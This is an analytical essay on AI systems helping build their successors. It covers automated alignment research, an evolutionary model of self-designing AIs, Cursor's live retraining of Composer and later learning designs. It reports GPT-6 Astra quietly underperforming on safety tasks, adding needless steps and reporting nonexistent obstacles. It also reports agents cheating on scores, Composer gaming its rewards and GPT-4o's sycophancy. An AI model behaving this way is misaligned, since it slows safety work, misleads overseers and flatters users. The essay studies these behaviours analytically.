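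The effect of all this on the speed of progress is harder to estimate. OpenAI's internal index of model capability has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 points a year since late 2024 on Epoch AI's index, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026). The two indexes use different tests, but the figures suggest a modest gain at most. METR estimated a much larger gain at Anthropic. It found that the company's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, and it attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI's part in the research.

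The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. Who is right matters little for the claim about outside supply, because competition helped determine how soon new variation appeared either way. If AI agents caused the acceleration, the models that won the last round of competition helped make the next ones. If spending caused it, much of the money came from customers and from investors who hoped for more customers.

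### Research with and without a clear score

Anthropic has tested whether agents can carry out a whole alignment research project. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten kinds of failure to reduce, one at a time. The failures included deception, sycophancy and complying with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions.

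Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method and data, and trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate evaluator scored the result on public safety benchmarks, and the agent used the score to plan its next attempt, repeating the cycle for up to 48 hours. The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, depending on the failure, according to Diario TI's *Un estudio de Anthropic explora cómo la IA puede mejorar la seguridad* (2026). They also improved results on a benchmark the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

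These methods outperformed the ideas of 28 experienced human researchers. However, each researcher had at most eight hours and could not revise a proposal after submitting it, while the agents made many attempts and kept the best. Chen and colleagues found that giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve their results.

Another of their experiments came closer to having one commercial model build another. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. It tested more than 50 solutions and settled on one that used about 2,400 training examples. In an automated audit of the ten failures, that solution closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic sold, which had gone through the company's full process. The audit covers only part of what Anthropic wants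 from a model.

In an experiment in the spring, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. They recovered 97% of the performance that weak supervision would otherwise lose, while two human researchers had recovered 23%. But when Anthropic applied the best method to Claude Sonnet 4, one of its commercial models, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*. The agents had partly exploited quirks of the small models they practiced on.

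In both experiments, agents could measure their progress with a score, which most research doesn't offer. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* tested agents on the main questions of two unpublished papers, giving them thousands of dollars of computing power and six days. The researchers who had written those papers reviewed the agents' attempts and rejected both. The agents had dropped promising directions after testing them on poor data, and had stopped with more than half of their budget for AI models unspent. The test covered only two cases, the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and developers have released stronger models since August. Still, the result fits OpenAI's experience that agents are better at carrying out research than at choosing what to research.

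### A model of AIs that design their successors

In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Kenneth Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, explores what would happen if AI systems did all the design work and people decided only how much computing power each design received. In biological evolution, later mutations can reverse a genetic change, but an AI might design a successor that has little in common with itself. Harris therefore places all possible programs on a branching tree. Each program's branches lead to the successors it might design, and none leads back to an earlier program.

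Each program has a probability of designing each of its possible successors. People do not control these probabilities, which depend on the program itself, but they do control its fitness, which is the amount of computing resources they allocate to its successors. With a fitness of 2, each copy of a program leads to two copies in the next generation.

OpenAI made a decision of this kind in August 2026, when it restricted work on Astra because the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power used for Astra-class models in one type of training fell by 59%. OpenAI reported that about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models. In Harris's terms, people reduced the fitness of one line of models and raised the fitness of others.

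A program's long-run success depends on its descendants as well as its own fitness. Start with one copy of program n, and let Z_n(s) be the total number of its descendants after s generations. If the limit exists, the program's lineage exponent is

g_n = lim Z_n(s)^(1/s) as s → ∞

A program's lineage exponent is the average factor by which its line of descent grows per generation in the long run. Suppose a popular assistant has a fitness of 3, but all its descendants have a fitness of 1. A less popular program has a fitness of 1, but it is good at research, and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. The assistant's line leads by three copies to one after one generation, but trails by three to four after three generations and by three to 512 after ten. The assistant's lineage exponent is 1, and the research program's is 2. If AIs designed their own successors, a talent for research would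 therefore matter more in the long run than current sales.

By Fisher's theorem, selection alone could not lower average growth in the worked example. But average fitness can fall once programs redesign themselves. Suppose the first program has a fitness of 2, and every program designs only one kind of successor, which is half as fit. One copy of the first program leads to two copies with a fitness of 1, then two with a fitness of 0.5, then one with a fitness of 0.25. Selection cannot stop the decline, because each generation contains only one kind of program. Harris shows that fitness can fall all the way to zero this way.

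The outcome changes if good designs survive alongside their successors. Harris's condition, which he calls η-locking, requires every program to have at least some fixed probability, η (eta), of producing a locked copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only more copies of itself. The table continues the example with η = 10%:

| Generations elapsed | Average fitness without locking | Average fitness with locking | Share of locked copies of the first program |
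|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 18% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.12 | 45% |
| 4 | 0.13 | 1.71 | 80% |

The locked copies of the first program double in every generation, and no other group grows, so average fitness recovers toward 2. Harris proves more generally that, with locking and a finite upper limit on fitness, average fitness approaches the highest value that any descendant of the first program can reach. Without such a limit, a program may be so successful that it swamps all the earlier locked copies, yet still produce many useless successors.

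Developers do something similar when they keep selling an older model after releasing a new one. Until they retire the older model, customers can stay with it if the new one disappoints.

High fitness is not necessarily good for people. In another version of the model, fitness is the sum of two independent parts, one from genuine capability and one from deceiving the people who evaluate the AI. Under the same conditions, both parts approach their maximum, because the sum cannot reach its maximum unless both do. Harris suggests allocating resources by objective tests instead of human judgment. AIs would then gain nothing by deceiving human evaluators, though they could still exploit flaws in the tests. Chen and colleagues' agents worked toward objective scores, and a later check judged 39 of 1,601 runs to involve cheating, according to Diario TI. Some agents cheated by repeating a method until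 chance produced a better score.

Harris calls the model extremely simplified. Its AIs do not communicate, form coalitions, or adapt their designs to rivals or to people's behavior. The tree also rules out merging two programs or reusing parts of an older one, although real developers constantly borrow from earlier and competing systems. The result on deception depends on capability and deception evolving independently. Since people still supply most of the ideas for new models, the theory describes a situation that OpenAI and Anthropic have only begun to approach.

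### Could a model's dispositions affect its successors?

In Harris's model, people control how much computing power a program's successors receive, but not what the program designs. In August 2026, OpenAI researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra did some kinds of research worse than others without telling its users. It added unnecessary steps to safety work, abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that did not exist.

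OpenAI then built pairs of coding tasks that differed only in their names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like capabilities research. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety versions and about 16% in the capabilities versions. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap, according to the passages Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

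Open refusals explain little of the difference. The gap was still 5 percentage points without them, and 4.7 points after OpenAI also removed the runs in which Astra's written reasoning contained a decision to withhold help. It fell to 0.75 points only when OpenAI removed every run whose reasoning expressed even a brief ethical doubt, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*. The gap was close to zero early in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, and grew as that stage went on.

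OpenAI found no evidence that Astra had a plan to obstruct safety research. The simplest explanation is excessive caution. Safety researchers often ask a model to do things that look harmful, such as training another model to evade monitoring, and Astra may have learned to avoid such work without learning to refuse it openly. An instruction to be careful made the gap 50% larger, which fits this explanation.

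Nobody has shown that this behavior changed any later model, and the idea that it could is an inference, though each step is plausible. If agents do a growing share of research and are worse at safety work, safeguards will take longer to develop than new capabilities. A developer in a hurry may then train or release a successor without a safeguard that would otherwise have been ready. Researchers may also drop a good safety method because an agent wrongly reported that it did not work. In the Price equation, this would be a change between parent and offspring, so it could happen even if customers did not prefer models like Astra.

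Mowshowitz worries about a more dangerous version, in which a misaligned model sabotages safety research and so passes its misalignment on to later generations. The findings on Astra do not show this, but a model's disposition can affect what gets built even if the model has no plan to do so.

People can also correct the problem. Researchers on one OpenAI project, an evaluation of sabotage by models, made no progress for days with Astra, then moved quickly after switching to another model. They could switch because they noticed something was wrong and had another model available. OpenAI's automated monitors had mostly missed the behavior. In employees' daily use, Astra's reasoning showed an explicit decision to withhold help silently in only 0.25% of safety requests, compared with 0.11% of capabilities requests. Researchers might never notice if a model did all its safety work slightly worse.

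### What developers still decide

OpenAI states that people set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. So however much agents contribute, customers get a new model only when a developer decides to release it. Part of the acceleration at Anthropic has stayed inside the company. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz observes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once with Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace. Anthropic's unreleased models make the acceleration much clearer.

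But competition influences these decisions. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress whether an industry-wide slowdown would violate antitrust law, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*. OpenAI can slow down alone without breaking antitrust law, so Altman's question suggests that the company sees a disadvantage in slowing down while its rivals continue.

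A developer has more to lose by withholding a model that can help with its research. If it withholds the model only from customers, it loses revenue but can still use the model to build the next one. If it also keeps the model out of its own research, as Anthropic now does for 14 days with each new frontier model, it loses some of that help too. Releasing a model, however, can help rivals. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that it classifies as "High" for AI self-improvement, according to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Other developers may be able to use it in their own research, as far as OpenAI's terms and safeguards allow.

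Releases therefore still limit delegation, but they are not independent of competition. If competition and AI-assisted research cut the time between releases from twelve months to six, the limit would rise twice as often, though still only when a developer put a new model into service.

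## Cursor's Composer: a coding model retrained on its users every few hours

In March 2026, Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, was releasing new versions of its programming model, Composer, as often as every five hours. It trained each version on users' reactions to the previous one. SpaceX bought the company in August and renamed the editor Grok Build on November 30, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

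### The five-hour cycle

Developers usually train programming agents in simulation. The agent gets a copy of a codebase and a task, makes several attempts, and receives higher rewards for better solutions. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, points out that simulating a computer is much easier than simulating the person using it. Models also sometimes recognize that they are in a simulation. Cursor's Federico Cassano said in Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model may then try tricks it would not use with real customers.

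Cursor therefore adds a stage of training on real sessions, which it calls real-time reinforcement learning. It first deploys a checkpoint, a saved state of the model's weights. The editor records how users respond, and Cursor collects billions of tokens of these interactions. It turns the responses into rewards and uses them to adjust all of the model's weights. It then runs the new checkpoint through a set of tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench. If the checkpoint does not perform significantly worse than the previous one, Cursor deploys it and starts collecting responses again. Each cycle takes about five hours.

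The hurry has a mathematical reason, which Cursor explained when it described an earlier and simpler use of the method. Cursor Tab is a small model that predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. It handled more than 400 million requests a day in 2025. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of its reward. Suppose Cursor wants a suggestion to appear only if the user is at least 25% likely to accept it. An accepted suggestion then earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

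0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so a model that maximizes its reward will stay silent when it is less sure than that. To find out how to change the weights, Cursor uses a result called the policy gradient theorem:

∇J(θ) = E[R(s, a) ∇ log π(a | s)]

θ stands for the model's weights, J for the average reward, s for the state of the user's code, a for the model's action, and R for the reward it gets. The term π(a | s) is the probability that the model takes action a in state s. The formula gives the direction to move the weights to make well-rewarded actions more likely.

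The average, E, covers the actions of the model that Cursor is training. An update changes how that model behaves, so the old records come from its predecessor. If the new version suggests whole functions where the old one suggested single lines, the records contain no user reactions to whole functions, and Cursor can collect them only by deploying the new version. For Tab, deploying a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. Jackson and colleagues warn that training Composer on older data would also make it more likely that a behavior is reinforced past the point where it helps.

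The Tab model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and rejected far fewer. The model had mostly learned when not to make a suggestion, which is useful to programmers but is a different kind of progress from learning to write code that the old model could not.

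### What the updates improved

Cursor measured the effect of retraining on Composer 1.5 in an A/B test, which gives different users different versions at the same time. The retrained version's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, its users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and its latency, the time users wait, was 10.3% lower.

Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, describe how Cursor makes such measurements when it tests its scaffold. Cursor checks what share of the agent's changes are still in the user's code after fixed intervals. It also has a language model read the user's replies and judge whether the user was satisfied. Moving on to the next feature counts as a good sign, and pasting in an error message counts as a bad one.

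None of the three results measures whether the code was correct or secure. Users may keep an edit because it is good or because they didn't look at it closely, and they have no reason to complain about a bug they haven't found. A model can also raise the share of edits that users keep by attempting safer ones. The test does not show whether Composer could complete harder tasks or whether users gave it more to do. Cursor also trains Composer on signs of user satisfaction, so some improvement in those signs is to be expected.

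The gains could still lead a firm to delegate a few more tasks, because it would spend less time correcting the agent. But Jackson and colleagues do not report how many updates produced these gains, so it is unclear how fast the loop was improving the model.

### Two ways Composer avoided bad rewards

Composer often calls tools, for example to read a file or run a command. At first, Cursor discarded every training example that contained an invalid call. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example avoided the negative reward for failing. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

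In the other failure, Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of the reward depended on its edits, so it could not lose reward for code it did not write. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward function meant that Composer always gained by asking more. The share of responses that contained edits fell steeply. Staff noticed the decline while monitoring the model and changed the reward function to stabilize the share.

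Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are a bigger risk with real users than in simulation, because the model can exploit any weakness in the way Cursor collects and scores data. They also think the tricks are harder to get away with. In simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, but real users notice when their work does not get done, so each attempt to cheat alerts Cursor to a flaw.

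This is plausible for the two failures they describe, since a user can see at once that a tool call failed or that the agent asked a needless question. It is less convincing for faults that take longer to show. If Composer learned to write code that looks tidy but is hard to maintain, users would react well for weeks, and the training loop would reinforce the habit hundreds of times.

Comparing each checkpoint with the last may also miss slow drift. At one update every five hours, Cursor can deploy about 34 checkpoints a week. If each one made edits 0.5% less often than its predecessor, no single comparison would look alarming, but after a week Composer would be making edits 16% less often. *How we compare model quality in Cursor* (Jain, 2026) explains that Cursor's experiments with live users catch problems that its benchmark misses, such as work that satisfies an automatic grader but feels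 worse to a programmer. However, those experiments can only start after some users have the new version.

### Larger gains from training in simulation

The live loop is a small part of how Cursor improves Composer. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, said the loop cannot create a good model from scratch, because people will not use a bad model and so it would get no feedback. The loop is also inefficient, because many of the chips sit idle while Cursor waits for fresh data.

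Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks AI, which supplied much of the computing infrastructure, called the live loop the "cherry on top." In simulation, he said, a model can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times, so training can compare good attempts with bad ones. With a real user the model gets one attempt, and a bad one wastes that person's time.

The main versions of Composer came from much larger training runs. *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that Cursor did 20 times as much reinforcement learning for Composer 1.5 as for Composer 1, on the same pretrained model, but does not name that model. The programmer Simon Willison noted that a Cursor researcher had avoided the question when people asked which model Composer 1 was built on.

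Composer 2, released in March 2026, is known to have started from Kimi K2.5, a model with published weights from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two stages of further training, first on a large body of text that was mostly code, and then by reinforcement learning in simulated Cursor sessions. In May, Cursor released Composer 2.5, which started from the same Kimi checkpoint. The two releases therefore give some idea of how much a developer can improve a fixed base model. The table combines figures from the technical report and Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, with Moonshot's own figures for Kimi K2.5 in parentheses.

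| Benchmark | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench-3 | 36.0% | 61.3% | – |
| CursorBench 3.1, with harder tasks | – | 52.2% | 63.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 47.3% (50.8%) | 61.7% | 69.3% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1% (73.0%) | 73.7% | 79.8% |

Further training raised the score on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, by 22 points, or by 18.5 using Moonshot's starting figure. The gain on SWE-bench Multilingual, which tests bug fixing in several programming languages, depends much more on the starting figure. It is 14.7 points using Cursor's measurement and 6.8 using Moonshot's. Composer 2 alone scored less than a point above Moonshot's figure for the model it started from.

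CursorBench shows the largest gain, 25 points from Kimi K2.5 to Composer 2, but it also favors Composer. Its tasks come from the work of Cursor's engineers, and the models attempt them in Cursor's scaffold. Composer, unlike Kimi, had trained in a close copy of that scaffold. Heule and Katz report that a model makes more mistakes when it has to use an unfamiliar format for editing files, so some of the 25 points probably reflect Composer's better fit with the scaffold. The two CursorBench rows also cannot be added together, because Composer 2 scored 9 points lower on the harder version.

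During Cursor's training run, the model's average score rose, and so did the share of tasks it solved at least once in several tries. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have brought new tasks within the model's reach. A common objection is that such training only makes a model choose more reliably among solutions it could already find occasionally, but in that case the share would have stayed flat as the average rose. A much larger number of tries might still have shown that some of the new tasks were within reach already.

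Cursor took the base as fixed, but only as a starting point for further training. Cursor's Lee Robinson said that about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 had gone into the base, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). For Composer 2.5, Cursor puts its own share at 85%. By these figures, Cursor used about three times as much computing power as Moonshot for Composer 2 and nearly six times as much for Composer 2.5. Both are better thought of as new model generations than as adjustments to an old one.

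Cursor attributes the progress of Composer 2.5 to larger-scale training, harder simulated tasks, and new methods. The company used 25 times as many artificial tasks as before and inserted hints at the point where the model had gone wrong. In one type of task, an agent removes a feature from a working program and the model has to rebuild it. Composer 2.5 sometimes cheated at these tasks too. It once recovered the outline of a deleted function from a leftover cache file, and another time it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a missing interface. Cursor found these tricks with AI monitoring tools. Training in simulation gives the developer a chance to find cheating before customers use the model.

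By May, Composer 2.5 scored 63.2% on CursorBench 3.1, close to Claude Opus 4.7 (64.8%) and GPT-5.5 (64.3%) at their highest settings. On Terminal-Bench it was far behind GPT-5.5, which scored 82.7%. We don't know whether more training could have closed that gap, because Cursor put its next large effort into other base models. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, the company trained that model jointly with SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI division, on data that included trillions of tokens from Cursor. Users' sessions thus also contributed to an ordinary release, months after they took place.

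Cursor had gone further than any other company in retraining a fixed base model, but it still saw reason to replace that base. The later Grok 4.7 has a larger base than Grok 4.6, and it scored 37.6% on a newer version of Terminal-Bench, compared with 20.3% for Grok 4.6, according to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7*. The base does not explain the whole difference, because Grok 4.7 also had a longer training run on harder problems.

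### When users approved of a worse model

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model most people used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The update had made the model sycophantic. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

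This was an ordinary update, the latest of several in the year since GPT-4o's launch. It added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers, and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' tendency to approve of agreeable answers had probably made the sycophancy worse.

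OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before deployment. It released the update, giving the favorable results more weight than the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

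The rollout started on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. After two days of monitoring, OpenAI could see by Sunday that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

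The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it relied on users' approval, as the reward did. If users prefer flattery, training on their approval produces a flattering model, which users in the test will also prefer. Cursor's A/B test has a similar weakness, though programming limits the damage. A program that crashes annoys its author however pleasant the agent was, while bad personal advice may feel helpful for a long time. Jackson and colleagues write that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it improves the model by definition. GPT-4o shows why that condition matters, since users approved in the moment of responses that OpenAI did not think were good for them.

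OpenAI responded by making its release process slower and more cautious. It promised to test for sycophancy, to block launches over behavior problems even when the A/B results looked good, and in some cases to add a trial phase for volunteers. It also decided to give more weight to the judgment of experts who talk with a model before release. A developer that updates its model every five hours could automate the sycophancy tests but could hardly fit a volunteer trial into each cycle.

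### A faster release schedule with less time for testing

Cursor's loop is still a series of releases. One developer trains the model, tests each checkpoint and deploys it, and its customers all use the same model, apart from temporary experiments. Jackson and colleagues do not say whether a person approves each checkpoint or good test results are enough, but either way Cursor sets the rule and can stop the process.

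Smaller, more frequent updates can let a firm delegate more work sooner. Suppose training steadily improves a model by enough to raise a firm's delegation ceiling by 2.5 percentage points a month, and the firm already delegates the 40% that the current version allows. With one release a year, the ceiling stays at 40% for twelve months and then jumps to 70%. With an update every five hours, the ceiling rises by less than 0.02 points at a time. If the firm increases its delegation by two points a month, it reaches 64% by the day the annual release would have arrived. The firm gets each improvement without waiting for the rest, although the model improves at the same rate on both schedules.

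Cursor's loop changes where the training signal comes from more than it changes how releases work. Customers' reactions help determine how each version differs from the last, so their preferences directly shape the model's weights. These include preferences for speed or agreeableness that a developer might not have chosen to reward. The loop also favors popular products, because user feedback is noisy and Cursor needs large batches of it to improve the model. A rival with a hundredth of Cursor's users would take about a hundred times as long to collect as much.

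Another difference is that Cursor has less time to test each model. OpenAI needed two days of monitoring to recognize the problem with GPT-4o. Cursor can deploy nine or ten checkpoints in that time, each trained on reactions to the one before, so a similar fault might pass through all of them before anybody noticed. Staff would then have to work out when it began, and returning to an earlier checkpoint would also undo later improvements. Customers have less time for testing too. If a firm spends a week testing a model before delegating more work to it, Cursor may have replaced the model some thirty times by the end.

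Cursor expects the time between updates to grow again as agents take on longer tasks. In March, most users reacted within an hour of an edit. An agent that works alone for many hours gets feedback less often, but that feedback is more informative because the user can judge a finished result. The loop would be harder to use for court cases, where results take much longer. A model retrained every few hours on a law firm's feedback would have to learn from the lawyers' opinions of its strategy before the case was decided.

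Cursor was also exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations, trained on how their programmers work. Cursor could still test each version before deploying it, but competing firms would no longer all receive the same model.

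## Deployed copies that each keep what they learn

Cursor tests each checkpoint of Composer before deploying it, and its customers share the same model. If an AI system instead learned separately at each firm, there would be no common version to test. Two firms that bought the same model in January could be using different models by June, neither of them released by a developer.

Firms would have good reason to want copies that keep what they learn, because much of what an employee knows is useful only to one employer. Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* gives the example of a biologist who examines slides to decide whether a dot is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher told her that a developer could easily train a model to do this. But laboratories prepare their slides differently, and Patel argues that nobody could profitably build a training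 process for every small task in every laboratory. An AI that learned on the job would pick up a laboratory's methods by working there.

### Three ways to keep what agents learn

Patel credits Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, with the idea of a "hive mind", in which agents do different jobs and a central model learns in batches from what they have all learned. The agents' work produces the new variants, but the developer decides which lessons to combine and can test the result before releasing it. Cursor's loop is a simple version of this design. As long as agents change only when the developer releases a new version, a hive mind amounts to faster releases. If they also keep learning between batches, customers will temporarily use untested versions.

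Patel thinks continual learning will improve gradually over five to ten years, and that rivals will soon copy each advance. He therefore doesn't expect the first developer that makes progress on it to leave the others behind.

A developer could also let each customer's copy keep what it learns. With 10,000 customers, there would then be 10,000 variants, each developing from its own earlier state. A bank might insist on this, since pooling what the copies learn would pass its methods on to competitors. The developer can still freeze the copies or return them to an earlier state if it runs them on its own computers, but if a customer runs a model with published weights, only the customer can do so.

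In a third design, agents pass lessons to each other without the developer's involvement. The essay *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* predicts that agents that learn on the job will share memory banks or even weight updates, because telling each other everything in conversation would be inefficient. Its early example is Claude Code, where several agents working on one task share a file of instructions. *Learning on the Job* (2026) found that records of experience stored outside a model's weights were still useful to other models, so an organization can give one agent's records to any of its other agents. An agent can thus inherit lessons from many others at once. It can refuse a lesson, but nobody can withdraw that lesson from every agent that has already copied it.

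| Design | Who creates variants | Variants in use | What a new version inherits | Who can stop an update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled by the developer | Agents at work, then the developer | One, or a few specialized ones | Lessons from all customers | The developer |
| Separate for each customer | Each customer's copy | One per customer | That copy's own lessons | The customer, and the developer if it runs the copy |
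| Passed between agents | Any agent | No fixed number | Lessons from any agent it copies | Each recipient, for itself |

Copies that learn separately come to differ and keep those differences, but a good copy spreads only if the firm using it grows. When agents can copy what other agents have learned, a lesson can spread through an industry even if the firm where it began stays the same size.

### Steady learning compared with a release every six months

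In the worked example, competition left almost every firm delegating 40% of its decisions. Suppose the firms' AI now learns on the job, which raises each firm's ceiling and adds two percentage points of delegation a month. Average delegation reaches 52% after six months and 64% after a year.

Releases that added 12 points every six months would produce the same average pace as steady learning. Firms whose AI learned steadily would only get each improvement sooner, as with Cursor's frequent updates. They would average 52% over the year, compared with 46% for firms that waited for releases, an average lead of three months.

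Separate copies would also diverge. Suppose each firm's monthly gain averages two points, with a standard deviation of one point, and is independent of other firms' gains and its own earlier gains. The variances of independent gains add, so after 12 months the variance of a firm's total gain is 12 × 1² = 12, and the standard deviation is √12 ≈ 3.5 points.

These differences give selection something to work on. Under the example's growth rule, w = 1 + z, the covariance of growth and delegation is simply the variance of delegation. Written as a fraction, 3.5 points is 0.035, and its square is about 0.0012. Dividing by the average growth factor gives the selection term of the Price equation:

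0.0012 / 1.64 ≈ 0.0007

Selection therefore adds about 0.07 percentage points per period. If a period is a month, learning adds almost 30 times as much, but a period that short would also mean that firms that delegate 64% grow by 64% a month. If a period is a year, selection adds only about 0.006 points a month.

| Months of learning | Average delegation | Standard deviation between firms | Learning adds per month | Selection adds per month, monthly growth rule | Selection adds per month, yearly growth rule |
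|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 52% | 2.4 points | 2 points | 0.04 points | 0.003 points |
| 12 | 64% | 3.5 points | 2 points | 0.07 points | 0.006 points |
| 24 | 88% | 4.9 points | 2 points | 0.13 points | 0.011 points |

The table leaves out selection's small effect on the average and the spread. A steeper reward for delegation would not change the result much. Even if a firm's monthly growth factor were proportional to its delegation, selection would add only about 0.19 points in a month (0.0012 / 0.64). To match two points of learning after a year, competition would have to eliminate in one month roughly the 35% of firms that delegate least.

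The assumption of independent gains matters more. Some firms may learn faster every month, perhaps because they keep better records or correct their AI more carefully. If firms' long-run learning rates had a standard deviation of one point a month, the spread after a year would be 12 points instead of 3.5. Selection would then add about 0.9 points a month under the monthly growth rule and 0.07 under the yearly one. Selection would still be slower than learning, but it would gradually favor the firms whose AI learns fastest.

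### Guided variation and biased transmission

The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson drew a similar distinction in their book *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985). In guided variation, people improve an inherited practice through their own experience, and others then learn the improved version without choosing whom to learn from. In biased transmission, people prefer to copy some practices, or some people, over others.

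In *The cultural evolution of technology*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich illustrate biased transmission with a man who notices that his uncle's bow shoots farther than his own. The uncle's bow is thicker and less tapered, and its string is attached differently. The nephew copies all three features, though only the attachment makes a difference. He can do this without understanding why the bow is better, as long as there is a better bow to copy. Guided variation doesn't require one, because people who all start with identical bows can improve them by trial and error.

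The tutorial chapter *Biased transmission* shows the difference in a simulation of 10,000 people. At first, 1% of them have a favored trait, and anyone who meets a person with the trait has a 10% chance of adopting it. The trait spreads slowly while few people have it, then quickly, then slowly again when few people are left to convert. It would never appear if nobody had it at the start. If people instead switch to the trait on their own, the change is fastest at the beginning, because each person's chance of switching does not depend on what others do.

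The two points a month in the example are guided variation. They would accumulate even if every firm were identical and none ever went bankrupt. The reply to the competition argument is therefore limited, because a firm whose AI learns on the job can reach a level of delegation that no firm has tried and no developer has released a model for.

Agents that share their lessons would add biased transmission, which can act on differences between firms much faster than growth and bankruptcy can. In an industry of 100 firms where delegation has a standard deviation of 3.5 points, the leading firm would typically be almost nine points above the average. If every other firm copied the memory of the leader's agent and gained the full benefit, average delegation would rise by nearly nine points at once, equivalent to more than four months of learning. With 10,000 firms, the leader would be about 13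 points above the average.

These are upper limits, because part of what an agent learns is specific to its firm. One laboratory's way of preparing slides may be useless or misleading in another. Copying the leader also removes the differences between firms, so the firms would have to learn separately for a while before copying could help as much again.

If delegation rises steadily across an industry, it may be hard to tell from outside whether firms are copying the most successful firms or each firm's AI is learning the same things independently. Mesoudi (2020), in *Cultural selection and biased transformation*, simulated a population in which a trait starts at about 10 and can rise to 100. The trait approached the maximum both when people copied the most successful member of the previous generation and when they copied at random but tended to improve on what they copied.

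### How much learning and search speed up adaptation

In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) compare selection and learning in a mathematical model, then add a third process in which an agent searches for its own improvements. In the model, each member of a population chooses one of two actions. The environment is in one of two states in each generation, and only members whose action suits that state have offspring. A family line whose members all chose the same action would die out when the other state occurred. The best policy is to divide members between the actions in proportion to how often each succeeds.

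Suppose one action succeeds with probability p and a share f of a line's members choose it. The line then loses some growth in each generation compared with the best policy. Lo and Zhao call this loss growth regret:

R = p log(p/f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

Regret is zero only when f equals p. In their main example, p changes permanently from 0.4 to 0.6. One member in 10,000 already behaves in the way that suits the new environment, and the rest follow the old policy. They can adapt in three ways:

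- Darwinian: behavior stays fixed, and the well-adapted line has to outgrow the other.
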